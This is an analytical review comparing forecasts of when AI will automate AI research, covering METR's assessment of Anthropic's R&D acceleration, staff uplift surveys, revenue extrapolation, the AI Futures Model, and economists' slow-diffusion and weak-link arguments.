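The same survey also asked respondents about the value of their work in different years, using the same wording for each. They put it at 1.3 times its unaided level in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The gain over the unaided level rose from 0.3 to 1 between 2025 and 2026, doubling about every seven months. The predicted rise to 1.5 implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Value isn't the same as coding speed, and the respondents may be poor forecasters, but they evidently did not expect their gains to keep growing exponentially at the recent rate.

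### Anthropic's staff survey

The highest estimate comes from Anthropic, whose employees estimated in April 2026 how many times as productive AI made them. The geometric mean of their answers, which reduces the influence of a few very high ones, was 4, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. The productivity gain had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

Lifland and colleagues thought this was too fast to extrapolate because the April answers came after Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They worked out when a model that good would have appeared on that trend, which lengthened the seven months to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then settled on a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both sensed that growth was slower.

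In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called on Anthropic to disclose the questions it had asked and how long people had spent answering them. A real fourfold gain would have "radically" shortened Greenblatt's timelines, according to the rest of the title. Greenblatt estimated a 1.7-fold gain, though for all research labour rather than coding alone.

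The answers also seem to depend on whom Anthropic asks. A post by wunan reports that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, gave a median of 2 and a mean above 3, much higher than the 1.25 from around the same time. METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

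Records of output don't rely on self-assessment, but they can overstate productivity gains. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Lifland and colleagues expected staff to exaggerate but argued that this would distort the trend only if the exaggeration had grown. They are right if employees always inflate the gain by the same proportion. If the true gain is a third of the reported one throughout, uplift today is 2 instead of 4 and the doubling time is unchanged. But if the early answers were accurate and true uplift in April was 2, the gain doubled only twice over the adjusted year, about once every six months, and the wait from 2x is 27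 months instead of 15. Enthusiasm about Mythos could easily have inflated the later answers in this way. Kokotajlo's figure of five months allows for some of this inflation, but he had no measurement of how much to allow for.

### Extrapolating revenue

Companies pay for AI that does useful work, so the forecasters also used revenue as a sign of how capable AI is. They related it to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading developer's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and in August they estimated that the index was rising by 15 points a year. They then guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when it first reached AC. Because the model relates revenue to the index rather than directly to time, it can allow for a slowdown in data centres or a speed-up from automated research.

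The forecasters expected revenue to grow fivefold to sevenfold a year, more slowly than it had been growing. If AC arrives when revenue is ten times today's, it is 12 months away at the past growth rate and 17 months away at fivefold annual growth. If AC arrives when revenue is a hundred times today's, those waits double. The guess about revenue at AC could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten, whereas the forecasters' two values for uplift at AC differ by less than a factor of two.

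Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to coding ability, such as when a company devotes more of its chips to serving customers, raises its prices or takes business from a competitor. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributed the recent acceleration in industry revenue to Anthropic and suggested that Anthropic's growth might slow to the industry's rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI. A forecaster who extrapolates from the leading company's growth could mistake such a gain in market share for progress in AI.

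### Whether three methods are three pieces of evidence

Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on the time horizon, uplift and revenue gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied, so he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. He also compared real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

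The raw data behind the three methods are partly independent, since benchmark results, staff surveys and company accounts can go wrong in different ways. The inputs are much less independent, because one person chose all the thresholds and growth rates after using the same AI models and reading the same news, and all three methods use the same projection of effective compute. Someone who already suspects that AC is two years away will tend to find a present uplift of 2 and a threshold of 20 reasonable. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, and disclosed that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for it.

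The uplift table shows how little the data constrain the answer. If Kokotajlo had set the present uplift at 1.2, which is within the range of METR's study, that method would have given May 2029 and the agreement would have disappeared. In August, the forecasters' overall medians for AC were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). These medians include adjustments for factors outside the model, but forecasters using the same methods and data still ended up more than two years apart.

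Predictions fixed in advance are a fairer test, and *AI 2027* contains some. According to an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts, an early comparison found uplift at only 17% of the scenario's prediction for that date and revenue at 80% of its prediction. Revenue later overtook the prediction. Uplift scored poorly partly because the forecasters have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Even so, the two measures diverged widely when nobody could adjust the inputs. The agreement in August is therefore good evidence that Kokotajlo's beliefs were consistent, but only slight evidence that his date was right.

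### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a different kind of measurement, based on how fast one company's models were improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

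The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's chart, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows the rate rising from about 15 points a year to about 29.

That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analysis choices, including how to estimate question difficulty, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's overall judgement was a doubling on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3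 or 3.

METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain.

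That uncertainty is reasonable, because human inventions can also accelerate progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. Those models first appeared within METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain the further rise after October 2025, but a newer technique might. Anthropic said in April that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, not AI assistance. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

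Readers can't check the attribution. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and, METR says, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

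Anthropic's own account gives the estimate some support. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of its report put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

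Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the quickest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the review.

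### From METR's estimate to a date

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts that relied on it more than on any other source. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 0.72, which implies about the same speed-up. Starting instead from the 1.4 that METR found across all developers gives only about 1.3.

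Raising the pace of progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity, because labour is only one input to research. If doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of software progress by 23%, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a company would need almost six times as many researchers to raise that pace 1.7-fold. It would need still more to raise the pace of all progress by the same factor, because part of that progress comes from extra compute.

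Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. In August, even the most aggressive of the three versions of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They estimated that the acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and they made new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways.

| Method | What the forecasters extended | Date for SAR |
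|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace of improvement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported gains, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated each research task | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Growth in the extra uplift that each point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Feedback from AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
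| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method gives July if every input takes its central value and September if the inputs vary. A rough calculation shows why the recent pace has so much influence. If AI matched a median company researcher in September 2026 and then improved at the slope Lifland used in August, it would reach the level of a top researcher 16 months later, in January 2028. If progress ran twice as fast, it would get there in May 2027.

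The method based on uplift per ECI point gives two dates for SAR, depending on when AI began to help. If the staff's reports of past uplift are accurate, the date is December. If AI contributed almost nothing a year earlier, nearly all of the speed-up came in the past twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the date is July. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which depends on the disputed size of returns to research.

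Lifland and colleagues got the earliest date by keeping their old model and its input ranges but discarding every simulation that did not match the measured acceleration. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, and automation sped up progress further after that. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because the simulations that passed both tests tended to have slower growth.

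Filtering in this way treats an uncertain estimate as if it were known. Suppose METR's result is six times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as it is if the speed-up is lower. That evidence would raise a 4% probability to only 20%. The same model, with the same input ranges, produced both the 4% and the February date, so if Lifland and colleagues reject the 4% because the model now looks wrong, they have reason to doubt the date too. The simpler extrapolations, which mostly give the second half of 2027 or later, are safer to rely on.

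Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in both the model's inputs and its structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion, though one of their leading candidates concerned coding shortly before AC. Halstead had identified another possible cause in August. The model used eight-month-old investment figures and made little allowance for a rumoured backlog of improvements in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), which might push progress in 2026 above the trend. If that is what happened, people contributed more to the progress than METR estimated, and the forecasters should have changed their view of the recent pace more than their view of automation.

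The authors shared an expectation of SAR in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Only the labour uplift method in the table put SAR in 2028. The authors thought an exponential might be too conservative for this method, but that self-reports might be too optimistic.

### What measurement leaves open

Forecasters who measure uplift or the pace of progress at an AI company don't have to make the large assumption that AI research will resemble some other field. These measurements are better evidence about the present than the history of games or the size of the brain, but to predict the future, forecasters still have to choose a curve to extrapolate and a threshold.

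With so few points to fit, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Lifland and colleagues used two speed-ups in filtering, 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. A straight line through them reaches 2.7 in November 2027. If the gain above 1 instead grows exponentially, it multiplies by 3.5 every six months, and the speed-up reaches 9.6 by then. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could be less than a year away also depends on the acceleration compounding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding that no visible bottleneck or strong diminishing return would prevent further acceleration. That makes compounding more plausible, but seeing no bottlenecks at a 1.7-fold speed-up is weak evidence about what would happen at tenfold, when a company might run short of compute for experiments.

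A company's pace of progress does not show when it could do without its researchers. To define that threshold, Lifland and colleagues had to bring back research taste and judge how much of it AI already has. When they used uplift, they had to decide how large a speed-up full automation would bring, though no company has yet experienced it.

METR's measurements also have their own reference domain, which is one company's progress on well-specified tasks. Using them to forecast when SAR will arrive assumes that AI's ability to choose research directions will accelerate too, but METR warned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. METR's figure for all developers is also lower, so Anthropic's pace may not represent the whole industry.

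Repeated measurements would help to choose between the curves. By May 2027, the straight line gives a speed-up of 2.2 and the exponential gives about 3.5. A second assessment as precise as METR's first might just detect that difference. The filtered model's median date for SAR is February 2027, three months earlier.

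## Economic forecasts based on slow adoption and limited task savings

METR measured AI's effect inside a company that builds it, but economists more often estimate what AI will add to the productivity of a whole economy. Many expect a far smaller effect than the forecasts described so far. Some reason from how slowly firms adopted electricity and computers, while others add up what AI can save on individual tasks. Neither group was trying to predict when AI research will be automated, so their work is relevant to that question only if AI research resembles the rest of the economy or depends on it.

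### From invention to diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but slowly.

*AI as Normal Technology* divides the development and spread of AI into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. In adoption, a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion may then require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Narayanan's slides on the paper give an example from software, where the language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who use it to write simple apps are the early adopters. Each stage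 has its own limits on speed, and a better model does little to speed up the later stages.

The main historical example for these forecasts is the electrification of factories, as described by the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, electricity had hardly any visible effect on productivity. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, explain why. Early factories drove all their machines from one rotating shaft, and owners gained little by installing an electric motor to turn the same shaft. From the 1910s, small motors let each machine run independently, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and build assembly lines. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people, which they learned to do by trial and error.

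Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, partly because organisations are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. The two researchers had collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' futures, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution is often justified. A tool from the hospital software company Epic looked accurate in tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had made.

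Organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to learn each industry, or even each firm, separately. Some institutions barely change. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

### Productivity after electricity and computers

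Aghion and Bunel estimate AI's effect on growth from the productivity gains of the electricity and information technology waves. Labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, when factories were benefiting from electricity. In the United States it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% a year from 1996 to 2007, the peak years of the information technology wave. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade, leaving labour productivity about 8% to 14% higher than it would otherwise be. Growth fell back after both waves, so they expect AI's boost to be temporary too.

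This method attributes the whole change in growth to one technology. Aghion and Bunel left out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the effects of the First World War, but many things besides electricity changed in the 1920s.

The timing of the gains is even less certain than their size. Aghion and Bunel put the delay for electricity at about thirty years and start counting for AI in the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, which would put the gains in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the early 2050s. The precedent supports both dates because the history of electricity doesn't establish which event in AI corresponds to Edison's power station.

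Other technologies had different delays. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt improved the engine. The American boom of 1996 came about 25 years after the first microprocessor. Delays may be getting shorter, but three cases with debatable starting dates are weak evidence of a trend.

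In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everybody had one. The dynamo and the microscope had longer effects, the dynamo because it made further inventions possible across many industries and the microscope because it improved research itself. Aghion and Bunel state that their estimates exclude AI's effect on the production of new ideas, which is the effect that forecasters of automated AI research are mainly interested in.

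### Adoption so far

By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to this comparison that most of these people used AI rarely. It accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. A computer also cost far more to try than a chatbot.

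Their September 2025 essay distinguishes having access to AI from using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

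The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Revenue growth gives its position some support, since AI companies' revenue was a tiny share of world output in late 2025 but has been growing several-fold a year. However, revenue reflects what customers are willing to pay, and they may spend heavily on AI without producing much more, as a factory owner in 1900 could with electric motors.

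The productivity statistics are ambiguous as well. American output per hour grew by about 2.2% a year from late 2022 to early 2026, compared with 1.05% in the 2010s. The difference is within the range Aghion and Bunel projected. But growth picked up before many people were using AI for much of their work, and the recovery from the pandemic may explain part of the increase.

### Acemoglu's calculation

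Economists can forecast AI's economic effect without a historical precedent by adding up the savings on individual tasks. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first circulated in 2024) starts from Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if a task accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by about 0.1%. The total productivity gain from AI is therefore the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

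Acemoglu built both figures from earlier studies:

- Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that language models could considerably speed up tasks making up 19.9% of GDP.
- Svanberg and colleagues found that firms could profitably use AI for 23% of the tasks that computer vision could do. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.6% of the economy.
- Two experiments suggested that AI cuts labour costs by 27%, the average of 40% for writing tasks and 14% for customer service.
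- Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, which reduces the overall saving to 14.4%.

The result is 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu also gave a lower figure of 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. He expected AI to save less on tasks where success depends on context and has no objective measure. Research taste would be an example.

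The inputs describe early and narrow uses of AI. The customer-service firm had introduced its assistant before ChatGPT existed, and the writing experiment used the first version of ChatGPT. The 23% figure is for systems that analyse images, at the costs of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper to use. Svanberg and colleagues' scenarios imply that roughly half the tasks become profitable to automate within ten years if costs fall by about a fifth every year, and about 80% if costs halve every year.

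Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and replaced the inputs. They took a labour share of 0.57 from Acemoglu, although his 14.4% figure implies a share of about 0.53.

| Version | Tasks exposed | Profitable to automate | Labour cost saved | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Aghion and Bunel, low | 18.5% | 23% | 27% | 0.65% |
| Aghion and Bunel, baseline | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |
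| Aghion and Bunel, high | 68% | 80% | 40% | 12.4% |

Their baseline is ten times Acemoglu's result. The largest part of the difference comes from a threefold increase in exposure, which they take from a study of the abilities each job requires rather than its individual tasks. The two economists concede that this study measured a share of tasks, not of GDP.

Later estimates mostly fall between these two. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) reran Acemoglu's method, counting a job as exposed if AI could do at least half of its activities. According to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), this put 40% of labour income at risk of automation. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reports the result as a 1.5% increase in American GDP by 2035. *Miracle or Myth?*, a paper for the OECD, used a similar method and estimated that AI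 would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

Other economists extrapolate from a different reference domain, past investment in software. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, a summary of a talk by the economist Jonathan Haskel, gives a central estimate of up to 1 point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe.

Newer evidence clearly supports higher values for some of Acemoglu's inputs, especially the share of tasks that AI can do profitably. The evidence on task savings is less consistent. Results in software alone range from a slowdown in METR's first trial to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

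However, no choice of inputs would make the formula produce explosive growth. If AI could do every task in the economy at no labour cost, the first three inputs would all be 100%, and with a labour share of 0.57 the gain would be 57% over ten years, or about 4.6% a year. That is implausibly small for an economy with no need for workers. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and the formula leaves out what happens when a richer economy builds more machines or when AI makes discoveries. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* fairly objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's economic effects as a whole while excluding the most important ones. His 0.66% is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2023 would have added if it had never improved, but a forecaster can't use it to predict how far AI will improve.

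### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes the possibility of very capable AI more seriously but still expects slow growth. He argues that production is like a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of working parts, but the failure of one rubber seal destroyed it in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

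Radiology is a good example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016.

The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks rather than between labour and compute. When this elasticity is below 1, every task is essential. The table shows how much total output rises if AI can do an unlimited amount of some tasks, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and tasks of equal importance.

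| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Output if the people it replaces stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02x | 1.04x |
| 50% | 2x | 4x |
| 70% | 3.3x | 11x |
| 90% | 10x | 100x |
| 99% | 100x | 10,000x |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only a few percent richer. Output rises dramatically only when few tasks remain to be automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking of AI's work will be the last weak link and could prevent a singularity even if AI did 99% of everything else. The table suggests that checking could prevent one, but only after output had grown at least a hundredfold.

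Weak links alone don't make growth slow. Davidson's takeoff model uses the same arithmetic with a slightly higher elasticity, yet its median takeoff lasts about three years, mostly because AI takes over the tasks faster in his model.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that pace from the past. They find that machines' productivity on a typical task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Most growth has come from handing more tasks to machines, and if American businesses had stopped doing so in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call heroic.

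They then make two projections. If automation continues at the pace of American private business as a whole, economic growth accelerates barely noticeably, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and the model breaks down around 2060 because incomes become infinite. Both projections include weak links in production, so the difference between them comes entirely from the choice of reference domain.

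Critics think even the faster projection is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but expects at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. That seems only partly right, because someone who accepted all the model's weak links but expected AI to take over tasks ten times as fast would still side with the optimists.

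### Whether AI research is typical of the economy

A skeptic can turn the slow spread of earlier technologies into an argument about AI research:

1. New technologies spread slowly through the economy.
2. AI research is part of the economy.
3. AI will therefore be slow to automate AI research.

The first premise has good historical support and the second is true, but the conclusion follows only if AI research is typical. Adoption can be very fast in one industry even when it is slow overall. Jones and Tonetti's figures show that the computer industry automated its work much faster than the average business.

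The causes of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor identify are also mostly weaker inside an AI company.

| Cause of delay | In most firms | In an AI company's research |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Strict in medicine and transport | Few for internal work |
| Unwritten knowledge | The AI's developer lacks it | The developer's own staff have it |
| Learning to use new tools | Takes employees months or years | Users can ask the people who built them |
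| Judging AI's work | Often slow or subjective | Quick for most code, slow for research directions |
| Real-world trials | Often necessary | Seldom necessary for better algorithms |

Hardly any ChatGPT users were trying reasoning models in 2025, but AI companies were beginning to leave much of their programming to AI. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge has risen steeply since 2024. This rise overstates the gain in productivity, but it is strong evidence that the company did not need decades to adopt its own tools.

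Narayanan and Kapoor never relied on the history of electricity to argue against an early date for automated AI research. They say their case for slow economic effects holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because a method has no economic effect until people use it. Someone who makes that argument is extending theirs to a question they set aside. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related criticism of the two researchers themselves, objecting that AI wouldn't be the same kind of thing as past technologies just because its effects arrived gradually. But it grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

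They have separate reasons to doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically. One is that the field may be bad at finding new ideas. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but a study of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have relied on the transformer for most of the past decade. Automated researchers that learn from this literature might also favor popular ideas, although a company could assign thousands of them to unpopular ones at little cost.

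Experiments are another limit. Research on people or institutions, such as drug trials and economic policy, can't go much faster than societies allow. Most research on algorithms needs chips rather than human subjects, so the skeptic's case there depends on how well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Unwritten knowledge matters even inside AI companies. Skilled outsiders, for instance, were much slower than METR's staff at working on METR's code. An AI would also start without this knowledge, but a company can record its researchers' work and train the AI on it, which an outside developer usually can't do.

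The most important reply concerns what AI can learn in a laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that each advance depends on feedback from products in use. Self-driving cars needed about twenty years of such feedback, while AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, needed a few hours of playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI can't get around the need for outside feedback by improving its own design.

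This is plausible for skills such as managing a business. It is less convincing for making training more efficient, which a company can test on its own chips. An AI could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining mediocre at jobs that need outside feedback. It would meet the definition of a superhuman AI researcher but have little effect on the economy, at least until it found a way for AI to learn from less feedback.

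Slow adoption could still delay AI research indirectly. AI companies pay for chips with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. If businesses adopt AI slowly, revenue will fall short of expectations and computing power will grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *GATE* includes this connection between output and investment. The connection is a better reason to link AI research to the wider economy than the analogy with electricity, and forecasters can check it every quarter in the companies' accounts.

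### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, came out of a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft.

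The five agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Until then, they expected firms to hand tasks to AI gradually. They also applied the weak-link argument to AI research. When AI automates one part of the research, they expected another part to become the bottleneck, so that progress accelerates "but not dramatically so". Kokotajlo and Lifland had already accounted for this in their forecast, in which a superhuman coder speeds up coding far more than research.

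Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal and their framework will have failed. They don't expect this. They regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so they think nobody can build it by scaling up language models in a laboratory. One reader doubted that feedback would be scarce, because so many sensors and AI products are already in use. Access to data from these sources would help, but it would not speed up feedback that takes years to arrive, such as whether a business strategy worked.

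The two sides also interpreted the same test results differently. All five thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen regarded some of these, including RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the benchmarks measure real work poorly, and expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

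The agreement on dates has not lasted. In the statement, all five said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. A year later, Lifland and colleagues thought AI able to automate all white-collar work might well arrive before 2028.

The prediction about bottlenecks has held up better, but only loosely. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, which is a large acceleration for a company that still relies on human researchers but far smaller than the increase in the amount of code. A reader of the statement asked whether the world would still count as normal if AI did 60–70% of research tasks and people supplied the ideas. On the assumptions of the weak-link table, unlimited AI labour on 70% of tasks would multiply research output by 3.3 to 11, which most people would call dramatic. A shortage of computing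 power could keep the increase well below that, and the statement doesn't specify how much acceleration would count against either side.

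## How much the dates change with the reference domain

Published dates for automated AI research and similar milestones range from 2027 to 2050. The forecasters' different reference domains may not explain this spread. Changing a single input to a model based on METR's time horizon can move its date by two decades, and Kokotajlo got almost the same date from three different series.

A forecast date depends on at least four choices: the reference domain, the curve, the threshold and the structure of the model. In Lifland and Jurkovic's first method, the domain was coding tasks, with progress measured by the time horizon. The curve depended on whether each doubling would take less time than the last or the same time. Lifland set the threshold at ten years and Jurkovic at 1.5 months. The model's structure covers everything else that can affect progress, such as AI speeding up research or companies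 running short of chips. One could measure the domain's effect by changing it and holding the other three choices fixed. Nobody has published exactly that comparison, but some forecasts come close.

### Changing the domain

The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model comes closest. It uses one milestone, AC, and one model structure, but the user can set the compute that AC requires from the time horizon, uplift or revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the three settings gave similar dates. The dates differed much more between forecasters. In Lifland and colleagues' update, Kokotajlo was 90% confident that AC would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070, although all three weighed the same three series.

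This is a mild test, because all three series are recent trends in AI. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared more varied methods, though these forecast different milestones. Their dates spanned about six years, from the late 2020s for Davidson's updated model to 2034 for *GATE*, with the revenue and time-horizon methods in between. Cotra's date of 2050 is later mainly because she assumed slower growth in compute and software, not because she used the brain as her reference domain.

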